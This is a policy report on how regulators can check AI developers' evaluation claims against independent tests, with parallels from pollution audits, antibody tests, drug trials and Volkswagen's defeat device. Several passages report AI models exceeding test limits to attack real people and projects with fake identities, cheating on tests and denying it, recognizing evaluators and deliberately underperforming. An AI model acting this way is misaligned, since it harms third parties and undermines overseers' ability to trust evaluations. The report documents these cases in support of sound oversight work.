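V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 by an average of about 2 points on the five science and mathematics benchmarks but trailed it by 13 points on the other four.

To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations, item response theory. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as an exam question with difficulty δ. The chance that the model succeeds is

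p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI uses a computer to find the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. It then puts ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, give or take 28, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 199-point gap between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 means that Opus 4.6 has 10^(199/400), or about 3.1, times the odds of solving a given task. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 would have about a 76% chance.

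A single ability score depends on how the evaluator weights the fields. CAISI weighted all five equally, so the three mathematics benchmarks, where V4 Pro did well, counted for a fifth of the total rather than a third. This weighting is reasonable, but a different one would have changed the eight-month estimate.

DeepSeek's own figures could all be correct. CAISI had reproduced one of them, and most of the disagreement came from each side's choice of tests. In terms of the earlier formula, the bias was in the question and the design, so reanalyzing DeepSeek's records could not have removed it.

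The reason V4 Pro did worse on CAISI's choice of tests is less clear. It may have seen public benchmarks in training, or it may really be weaker at long tasks. The gap with Opus 4.6 was 5 points on the public programming benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and 16 on the private one, which fits the first explanation. But SWE-bench Verified has many faulty tasks that hold down the best models' scores, which would also narrow the gap. V4 Pro also trailed by 14 points on the hacking benchmark, even though its challenges are public. A regulator worried about hacking could act on the 32% score without knowing why V4 Pro did worse.

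It should still treat 32% as a minimum. CAISI estimated that score from a subset of the tasks, and hacking scores can keep rising as budgets increase well past their usual levels.

CAISI is independent of DeepSeek but not neutral between countries. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying "American AI dominates". Choosing the benchmarks in advance helps guard against such bias, and a second checker in another country helps more. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that V4 Pro did as well as a model released five months earlier on short hacking tasks, and worse than one released seven months earlier on a long simulated attack. These results cover only hacking, so they don't contradict CAISI's eight-month figure.

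Both institutes tested GLM-5.2, so their results can be compared more directly. Using different short hacking tasks, both found it similar to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On AISI's simulated attacks, it was closer to a model nearly seven months older. The agreement on the short tasks makes an error by either institute less likely, though the two work closely together and use the same testing software.

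### How often independent results differ

Epoch AI, a research institute, compared developers' scores on GPQA Diamond with its own for eight models released between 2023 and 2025. The models are now dated, but the comparison is unusually systematic.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
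| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

The developers' scores were higher for six of the eight models, by about 0.7 points on average across all eight. None of the differences was statistically significant. (Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from another evaluator that the company endorsed.)

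With eight models, six or more positive differences would occur by chance about 14% of the time. Epoch's standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, so a developer would have had to overstate its score by roughly 4 to 6 points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. Combining the eight comparisons gives a 95% interval of about −1.2 to 2.5 points for the average overstatement, so developers could have been exaggerating, but only slightly.

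The matching scores are good news about GPQA Diamond, but they are weak evidence about private safety tests. GPQA questions are public and have four possible answers, so evaluators have few choices to make about tools or grading. Anyone with access to the model can repeat the test, so a developer that inflated its score would probably be caught. CAISI even uses agreement on GPQA to check its own set-up, and if the scores had differed, it would first have suspected its own installation.

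A private test of hacking ability has none of these protections. The harness and budget can greatly change the score, and outsiders can't repeat the test. The developer may also prefer a low score, whereas on GPQA it wants a high one.

Results differed much more on FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark Epoch created. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of the problems. The released model solved about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025 (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*).

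Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have scored higher because it used a better harness, more computing power or a different set of problems (180, compared with Epoch's 290). The different problems probably don't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means o3 solved 45. If Epoch's 290 problems included those 180, the same performance on them would give o3 a score of 15.5% (45 out of 290) even if it failed every new problem.

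The model had also changed. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before release, as saying that the public o3 was "a different model" and that all the released versions were smaller than the one it tested. OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. So OpenAI may not have reported anything false, but people who remembered only the 25% figure expected more than the product could do.

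An older example from medicine shows how much can depend on the definition of success. Epic, which makes hospital records software, sold a model that warned doctors when a patient was likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They measured how often the model gave a higher risk score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. Guessing would score 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but they found 63% in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert level they studied, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

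When the researchers also counted risk scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the figure rose to 80%, within Epic's range. A warning after sepsis has begun is much less useful, so the lower figure is better evidence of how much the model could help patients. Reanalyzing Epic's data with the right definition might have revealed part of this problem, but only if Epic had shared the data.

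Disagreements over AI models in 2026 are often about claims rather than scores. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 42% on PortBench, well below the 60% of the older Opus 4.6. Independent tests add most where the developer has reported nothing. Z.ai had published nothing about hacking, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material an agent reads. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tests of developing software exploits.

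### Where independent tests go wrong

Independent testers often have too little time or access. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23. Until the weights were out, UK AISI and CAISI had to rely on the existing hosting arrangements, so they could run only a selection of hacking tests. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

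They also gave the model ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network, and it completed one. The 95% interval for its success rate is 0.3% to 45%. If the true rate is 10%, all ten attempts would fail in about 35% of identical tests (0.9 to the power of 10), which would have led to the conclusion that the model could not complete the attack.

Small samples are especially dangerous when a model's true score is near a threshold. If the true score is 27% and the threshold is 20%, the model will score below the threshold by chance about one time in ten on a 50-task test, but almost never on a 400-task test. A regulator relying on the smaller test might therefore allow the release of a model it would have stopped after the larger one.

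A narrow error range covers only some of the uncertainty in a test score. CAISI's July 8 report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The joint assessment of Kimi K3, published two weeks later, gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on the same benchmark. Whatever the cause, the difference is more than twice the standard error in the first report, so a reader of that report would not have expected it.

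The checker may also test the wrong version. The model that outsiders examine before release may be stronger than the one customers receive, as with o3, or weaker if training continues. Safeguards can also change the results. CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their abilities, and left them on to measure how easily people could misuse the models. If it had confused the two configurations, it could have mistaken a well-guarded model for a weak one. A regulator should ask for both results, because people may later find a way around the safeguards.

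Developers often know better than outsiders how to get a model's best performance. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems when it could use a programming tool. According to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, the model solved only 11% in Epoch's own harness. CAISI avoided a smaller underestimate by testing GLM-5.2 with a prompt that Z.ai had published. Without the prompt, the model's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower. If, to stay independent, a checker refuses all help from the developer, its test may be less accurate.

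A regulator running its own tests can start with the developer's prompts and harness and then try to improve on them. If it doesn't have time to try, it should say so. UK AISI acknowledges that it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly because it didn't tailor its methods to each one.

Some problems affect both developers' tests and independent ones. AISI reports that every model it had checked for cheating attempted to cheat, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. Outside tests can also reveal who is running them. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name, despite staff efforts to prevent this.

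These weaknesses matter most when a model scores low, because the score may reflect a flawed test rather than a weak model. For example, none of Kimi K3's 41 attempts on ExploitBench gained full control over the target program, but its success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as about 7%, even before allowing for better elicitation. The AI Security Institute warned in 2024 that independent evaluation was too immature to certify a system as safe.

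A regulator can more easily put too much trust in a low score from an independent test than in one from the developer's own test. People expect a developer to understate danger, so they discount its low scores. A low score from a government institute looks more trustworthy, even though the institute may have had one week with the model while the developer had six months.

Finally, independent tests help only those who receive the results. In November 2026, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that nobody in the federal government or at the leading developers has a legal duty to listen to it.

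### When the two results disagree

When a developer and an outside checker get different scores, the difference alone doesn't show who is right. If the developer reports a 12% success rate and the checker gets 27%, the checker may have elicited more of the model's ability. It may also have used easier tasks, counted cheating as success, or tested a different version of the model. If the checker gets the lower score, the cause may be a fault in its test harness.

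An independent result that differs from a developer's doesn't necessarily disprove it. Epoch's score for o3 was 10% and OpenAI's was 25%, but the two figures may describe different models with different amounts of computing power. The 10% is a better guide to what users will get from the product, while a regulator worried about an attacker with a large budget would want to know about the 25%. Epoch could only list possible reasons for the gaps between its results and OpenAI's, and when discussing the o3-mini results, it said it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods.

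The two sides can usually make more progress by exchanging run records. Suppose, in the invented hacking example, that both ran the same model version once on the same 400 tasks.

| | Developer's attempt succeeded | Developer's attempt failed |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's attempt succeeded | 40 | 68 |
| Checker's attempt failed | 8 | 284 |

The developer has 48 successes (12%) and the checker has 108 (27%). They agree on 324 tasks, so they can start with the other 76.

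Of the 68 tasks graded as solved only in the checker's attempts, the developer's model had also solved 12, but the grader missed it. In another 45, the developer's attempt had run out of tokens or lacked a tool. In the last 11, the checker's model had copied the answer from a file that should not have been there. The corrected scores out of 400 are 60 for the developer, or 15%, and 97 for the checker, or about 24%. Both sides had made mistakes, but the checker's corrected score is still above the 20% threshold, and most of the remaining gap comes from the developer's weak elicitation.

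The eight tasks that only the developer's attempts solved are also worth reading. If the checker's tools crashed in all eight, the model can do at least 105 of the tasks, or 26%.

Sometimes the records only suggest why the two results differ. A model that ran out of tokens might have failed even with more. The developer and the checker can then change one thing at a time, for example by running the developer's harness with the checker's token budget on the disputed tasks. This requires much less testing than repeating both tests in full.

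Exchanging records also reveals the checker's private tasks to the developer, so the checker can't be sure that those tasks will still be new to the next model. The checker might therefore show the developer only the disputed attempts and replace those tasks afterwards. If the two sides used different tasks, they can't match attempts until both have run a shared sample, perhaps 50 tasks from each test.

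### Tests that reached real systems

An independent test can also harm uninvolved people. In 2026, models went beyond the intended limits of several hacking tests run by outside evaluators.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times in July with seven models. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would, and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to persuade its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

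Mistakes in the set-up contributed to the problem. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the permitted limits. No one had told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet. AISI had no system for monitoring the runs live, and discovered the problem when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic.

OpenAI (2026) reported a separate incident at Irregular. Irregular had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The fictional target in one challenge had the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real site.

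These were a small number of cases under unusual conditions, but they mean that a checker has to contain the agents it tests. That requires network controls, live monitoring, and staff who can stop a run. Containment also makes tests less realistic. Blocking internet access keeps an agent from reaching strangers, but it also prevents the agent from downloading tools that a real attacker would use, so its score may be too low. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default.

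Poor containment can also spoil the measurements. One agent in AISI's test left accounts and instructions on the public internet, and later agents found and used them. The usual formulas for uncertainty assume that attempts are independent. If one agent finds a way into a system and nine others follow its notes, a regulator learns little more from the ten successes than from one.

Simulated targets avoid some of these problems. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on simulated software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute could observe the behaviour without exposing real projects to it. However, a model that recognizes a simulation might act differently outside one.

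## Evidence from drugs, medical tests, cars and factories

Regulators of older industries have relied on companies' own evidence for decades. Drug companies pay for trials of their own drugs, carmakers measure their own cars' emissions, and factories in many places choose and pay the auditors who measure their pollution. In some of these industries, people later took new measurements and compared them with the original figures. Which check worked depended on what was wrong with the evidence. Repeating the same measurement could expose invented numbers, but not a test design that favoured the company.

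### Invented readings in Gujarat

Gujarat is a heavily industrial state in western India. Since 1996, its more polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit by a certified outside auditor, who visits three times a year and measures pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment in which they and the state's pollution regulator changed this arrangement.

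Under the system's formal safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At the price plants paid, many auditors could not have been taking all the readings they reported.

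The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, into a reformed system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings.

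The repeat visits count as reruns here because the college staff measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods. Near the end of the experiment, they also repeated readings at some plants in the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. The table compares the two systems at that point. "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum. The first three rows follow from the researchers' statistical estimates.

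| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the limit, all pollutants | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Repeat readings within the limit, all pollutants | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Auditors' dust readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat dust readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for dust, but the repeat visits found that 59% exceeded it.

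A regulator could have become suspicious from the auditors' data alone, because so many of their dust readings fell just under the limit. But Duflo and colleagues point out two innocent explanations. Plants might clean their smoke just enough to comply, or the government might have set the limit at a level that most plants could narrowly meet. In either case, the true readings would also cluster just under the limit, but the repeat visits showed that they didn't. Reanalysis could have raised the suspicion, but confirming it and identifying which plants were over the limit required new measurements.

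The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at plants in the reformed system, so the improvement came mostly from the new incentives rather than from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The reform didn't end false reporting, since auditors in the reformed system still reported far more dust readings just under the limit than the repeat visits found.

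Plants in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

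The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because nearly all the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from accurate reports. After its own inspections, the regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Plants responded to better evidence only where the regulator was likely to act on it.

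The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them, but it does offer some clues. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began at the start of the second year. Auditors who had recently had a reading repeated also became more accurate at plants in the ordinary system, presumably because they realized it could happen there too. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, repeat visits alone would do little if a plant could still hire the most lenient auditor. A regulator that copied only one of the changes shouldn't expect an 80% improvement.

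The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300, though they warn that both figures rest on strong assumptions.

Gujarat's auditors were already certified and came from outside the companies they audited. This is the most important lesson for AI, because some outside evaluators take money from the developers whose models they help to evaluate. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators invent results, and they have reputations to protect in a small field. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have better incentives in a market with few firms, but add that reporting in the United States hasn't stayed reliable without oversight, even in very concentrated markets.

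### Antibody tests that nobody had checked

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often had no data to examine when companies began selling COVID-19 antibody tests in the United States in 2020, whereas the regulator in Gujarat at least had readings. These tests look for antibodies in the blood, which suggest a past infection. Under a March 16 policy, a company could sell a test after notifying the FDA and saying it had validated the test. *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 175 tests entered the market. The FDA listed them on its website, which led some buyers to think it had approved them.

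An antibody test's sensitivity is the share of people with antibodies who test positive, and its specificity is the share of people without antibodies who test negative. The city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests with an advertised specificity of 97%. According to West and colleagues, the true figure was close to 20%.

Suppose 50 people in a town of 1,000 have had the virus. A test with 97% specificity would wrongly tell about 29 of the other 950 that they had antibodies, while a test with 20% specificity would wrongly tell 760. Anyone who took a positive result as proof of immunity might then have stopped taking precautions.

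On May 4, the FDA began requiring manufacturers to submit their data and set minimum levels of 90% for sensitivity and 95% for specificity. In this town, a test that just met both levels would find 45 of the 50 people with antibodies and wrongly flag about 48 others, so about half of its positive results would still be wrong.

The FDA also arranged for a National Cancer Institute laboratory to test the products independently. The laboratory already had experience with antibody tests from its research on HPV vaccines. It typically used a panel of 110 frozen blood samples. Thirty came from patients with a confirmed infection, and 80 dated from before 2020, when the virus was not yet known to be circulating in the country.

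With the panel, manufacturers no longer chose the samples. A company that validates its test on blood from very ill patients, who tend to have more antibodies, can truthfully report a high sensitivity. Recalculating that figure would not show a regulator how the test performs on people who had a mild infection. If the company's records describe the patients, the regulator may at least notice the problem.

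On June 16, the FDA withdrew its authorization from a test made by Chembio after the results showed that it performed poorly. BioSpace's *Concerns Over Open-Door Policy for COVID-19 Tests Cited in New FDA Letter* reports that the agency eventually removed 225 tests from its website. That number includes tests whose makers hadn't applied for authorization in time and tests that companies withdrew themselves, so not all 225 had failed in the laboratory.

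The FDA's published results also show that testing a small panel of samples leaves a lot of uncertainty. A product with a true specificity of 90%, well below the minimum, would score at least 95% on 80 negative samples about 9% of the time. One rapid test from Access Bio correctly identified all 30 positive samples and 78 of the 80 negative ones. The FDA estimates that if 5% of people have antibodies, 68% of that test's positive results would be correct, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 88%.

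The laboratory tested at least three products twice, on different panels. Each product detected 26 of 30 positive samples the first time (87%), below the original 90% minimum, and 28 of 30 the second time (93%). The FDA authorized all three and published both results and a combined figure for each. Publishing only the second result would have been as selective as a developer running a test several times and submitting the best score.

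The FDA stated that the panel had other limits. The samples were not chosen at random and may not have had the same range of antibody levels as the public. The panel also included only serum and plasma, so the results may not apply to blood from a finger prick, which many people would have used.

Two senior FDA officials, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, later admitted that the agency had let companies sell the tests too early (CNN, *FDA moved too fast to authorize coronavirus antibody tests*, 2021). They concluded that the government should be ready to evaluate tests before an outbreak begins, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. The FDA withdrew Chembio's authorization three months after the March policy. West and colleagues note that the FDA did not recall inaccurate tests that companies had already sold.

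### Well-run trials with favourable answers

Drug trials raise a harder problem, because a company can get a favourable answer from a trial that it runs well and reports accurately. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared trials paid for by manufacturers with other trials. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of trials in those papers at more than 8,000.

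Trials paid for by industry were 1.27 times as likely as other trials to find that the drug or device worked (95% interval about 1.2 to 1.4). If 50 of every 100 other trials found that a drug worked, about 64 of every 100 industry trials would. Industry trials were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). For harmful side effects, the ratio was 1.37, but the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is too wide to show whether sponsorship makes a difference.

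Conclusions also matched results less often in industry trials, with a ratio of 0.83. A reader can correct for this bias by relying on the results and ignoring the conclusions. The finding rests on only six papers, and it can't explain why the results themselves were more favourable.

Standard quality checks don't support the explanation that companies run worse trials. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2018), the journal version of the review, found no difference between industry trials and others in assigning patients to treatments at random, keeping track of those patients, or selectively reporting outcomes. Industry trials did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment. They were 1.25 times as likely to have a low risk of bias on that point.

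Quality checks of this kind cover how researchers carried out a trial, but not whether they asked the right question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new drug helps 60 of 100 patients. The best existing drug also helps 60 at its full dose, but only 45 at a low dose, and a placebo helps 40. Depending on which comparison the company chooses, a trial that passes every quality check could show no benefit over the full dose, a benefit of 15 percentage points over the low dose, or a benefit of 20 points over the placebo.

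The choice of outcome can also make a drug look more useful than it is. A drug may lower blood pressure within weeks without preventing heart attacks, and a short trial that measures only blood pressure wouldn't show that. Drug regulators can reanalyze individual patients' records and correct mistakes in the company's analysis, but they can't find out how patients would have done on a dose they never received. Giving patients too low a dose of a competing drug therefore has much the same effect as weak elicitation in an AI test, except that it weakens the competitor instead of the product under test.

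This explanation is plausible, but the review doesn't prove it. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several ways the reviewers think sponsors can influence a study, including through its question, design and analysis, selective reporting and "spin". The review's ratios don't show how much each contributes. The article also quotes the senior author, Lisa Bero, calling the evidence of bias "definitive". The evidence that industry trials have more favourable results is very strong, but part of the difference could have causes other than bias. Companies may be good at picking promising drugs, and they have little reason to pay for a large trial of a drug they expect to fail.

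Newer figures point the same way, though they come only from highly cited trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone, compared with 80% of those that also had other funding. Successful trials are probably cited more often, so both percentages are likely to be higher than for ordinary trials.

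Publishing the methods made no clear difference to how often the sponsor's product did well in these 409 trials. It did well in 90% of the trials with a public protocol and 84% of those without one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap was even smaller for public statistical analysis plans. This fits the earlier argument that fixing a plan in advance prevents later manipulation but not a favourable design. Reanalysis by outsiders would also have been difficult, because only five of the 409 trials simply made their data available.

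### Cars that detected the test

A methodology reviewer can see that a drug trial used a low dose. But the emissions tests of Volkswagen's diesel cars followed a standard procedure, with correct equipment and accurate readings, so the same kind of review would have found no fault with them.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets carmakers test their new models on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds, and submit the results. It then repeats some of the tests at its own laboratory in Michigan, including about 15% to 20% of those for fuel economy. These reruns have caught wrong numbers. In 2012, the EPA's audit tests led Hyundai and Kia to lower the fuel economy figures for about 900,000 cars, because the companies had made errors in their testing.

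Volkswagen's cars would have passed a confirmatory test of this kind. Their engine software detected when a car was on a test bench from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the software turned the controls down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog.

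Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the difference by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had hired them to measure the emissions of three diesel cars in ordinary driving, using portable equipment in the back of each car. Two were Volkswagens that had met the emissions limit in the laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit on the road too, so the roads and the equipment could not explain the Volkswagens' high emissions.

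The laboratory readings were genuine, so reanalyzing them would not have exposed the software. The researchers published their road measurements in May 2014, but Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a software update. California's regulator then tested updated cars, including under conditions that differed from the standard test, and found that emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. About 480,000 cars in the United States and 11 million worldwide had the software.

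The EPA responded by telling carmakers it would add tests under other driving conditions, which it did not disclose. It kept the standard test, which is still useful for comparing cars. The extra tests make it harder to write software that cuts emissions only during testing.

Volkswagen's software is the closest parallel to an AI model that detects a test and behaves better during it. The road measurements worked because the software treated them as ordinary driving. A second test in the same kind of laboratory would not have helped much, even one run by a completely independent organisation.

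### The power to order a new study

A regulator that suspects a study's design favours the company needs a way to get a different study. The European Union created one for food safety. Before a company can sell a new pesticide or food additive in the EU, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the risks, largely from studies that the company has commissioned. The European Commission acknowledged public complaints about this reliance on applicants' own studies. The complaints had intensified during a dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate, when more than a million people signed a petition calling for a ban and changes to the approval process.

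In 2019, the EU amended its General Food Law, *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002). A new Article 32d lets the Commission ask EFSA to commission publicly funded scientific studies to verify the evidence used in a risk assessment. This power is for exceptional circumstances, according to the summary on Parltrack, a database of EU legislation. The article gives serious controversies and conflicting results as the grounds. The applicant still has to prove that its product is safe.

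It's unclear whether the Commission has ever used the power, and the grounds for using it may be too narrow. Results can conflict only if somebody besides the applicant has already studied the product, so a new substance that only the company has studied may never qualify, even though outside evidence would be most valuable in that case. An AI regulator with a similar rule would have no conflicting results to cite before a model's release if nobody outside the company had tested it.

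EFSA's routine checks cover the quality of the safety studies that applicants submit. These studies must follow Good Laboratory Practice, a set of international rules for carrying out and recording such work. EFSA (2024) describes a project to develop a checklist for verifying this and try it on many studies. The checklist should help catch careless or badly documented work, but the drug trials suggest that a study can pass quality checks and still favour the company that paid for it.

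### How far the comparison with AI holds

In these cases, as in AI testing, a company with an interest in the result produces the evidence, and the regulator often decides by comparing a number with a threshold. These similarities matter most for choosing how to check the evidence.

The method that first raised suspicion in Gujarat would be harder to use for AI. A regulator could look for scores that fall just below a threshold, but it would have perhaps a few dozen submissions a year, with different tests and thresholds. Duflo and colleagues had over 13,000 readings from auditors. The regulator also wouldn't know how many scores to expect just below the threshold without independent tests for comparison.

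AI models change much faster than the products in these cases. A drug stays chemically the same for decades, so a trial that takes five years can still be useful. The Gujarat experiment ran for two years, and the researchers needed another six months to see its effect on pollution. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and by September the company had a new flagship model. Developers can also change the safeguards or the harness of a model that is already on sale. The FDA took three months to act on Chembio's test. A regulator that takes that long to test an AI model independently may get an accurate result for a model that few people still use. It would have to build its tests before it knows which model it will use them on. Shuren and Stenzel drew a similar lesson from the antibody tests.

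On the other hand, AI tests are cheap to repeat. A second drug trial needs new patients and may expose them to a worse treatment, which is a good reason for drug regulators to rely heavily on reanalysis. Britain's AI Security Institute reported a cost of $10 per attempt for long hacking tasks. At that rate, a regulator could rerun a 400-task test for about $4,000 in computing, though designing a new test and paying skilled staff would cost far more. The regulator can also test an exact copy of the model, whereas two batches of an antibody test may differ.

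AI models are easy to copy, but so are the questions used to test them, which lose much of their value once they leak. The National Cancer Institute, by contrast, could use the same kind of blood panel for many manufacturers, and a company that read the published results still didn't have the blood samples.

The biggest difference is that nobody has settled how to measure the harm an AI model could do. Gujarat limited dust to 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and an auditor's reading could be checked against a repeat reading. The antibody laboratory knew which patients had been infected, so it could count the tests' mistakes. AI evaluators can't check their tests this way, because they have no set of models known to be able to help a novice make a weapon.

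Evaluators can partly fill this gap by building models with a known fault. Taylor and colleagues trained two models to underperform and asked another team to find them. That team did poorly, but its results were useful because everyone could compare its answers with the truth. Still, a team that can find planted faults might miss those that arise in ordinary training.

Elicitation, or getting a model to show the most it can do, has no close counterpart in these industries, because a pollution meter only has to measure what a chimney emits. Car regulators face a mild version of the problem when they choose driving conditions for a test, but they can observe how people normally drive. An AI regulator has to guess what attackers will do, possibly before any have tried.

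Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that detected emissions tests, and the company could eventually admit it. An AI model may learn during training to recognize tests without anyone intending it. The threat of punishment can discourage a company from cheating, but it can't make the company disclose something it doesn't know. An investigator who suspects this behaviour in a model may find no engineer responsible and no line of code that proves it. The best equivalent of measuring a car's emissions on the road is evidence from the model's real use, but the developer holds most of that evidence, and much of it doesn't exist until after release.

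## Arrangements that combine both kinds of check

Developers hold most of the evidence about how their models behave in real use, so an outside checker who wants it has to work with them. The checker can still make some of the choices in a test. The table shows who makes each choice in four such arrangements.

| Arrangement | Design | Elicitation | Running | Scoring | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
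| Methodology review of OpenAI's gpt-oss | Developer, with outside advice | Developer, with outside advice | Developer | Developer | Reviewers need the developer's approval |
| Regulator's test, run by the developer | Regulator | Developer, unless the regulator sets a minimum | Developer, perhaps with a witness | Regulator | Regulator, as far as the law allows |
| METR's tests for its Frontier Risk Report | METR | METR | METR | METR | METR, after companies' redactions |
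| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Assessor, within an agreed scope | Assessor, within agreed access | Both | Assessor | Assessor, after OpenAI's redactions |

The elicitation column matters most, because reanalysis can't make up for weak elicitation.

### Reviewing a test that outsiders can't easily repeat

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further and remove its habit of refusing dangerous requests. To find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss, OpenAI deliberately trained the model to be as harmful as possible, a method called adversarial fine-tuning. It then checked whether the result reached the level its safety framework defines as "High" capability in areas such as biology or hacking.

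OpenAI asked outside experts to criticize this work instead of repeating it, for reasons it gives in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The experiments required infrastructure and skills that few organisations outside the major developers have. An outsider with fewer resources would probably have trained a less dangerous model and learned little about the worst case.

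Over several weeks, OpenAI gave the reviewers run records and details of its training method, and they sent back structured recommendations. OpenAI changed the final fine-tuning process as a result. It published a list of the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others.

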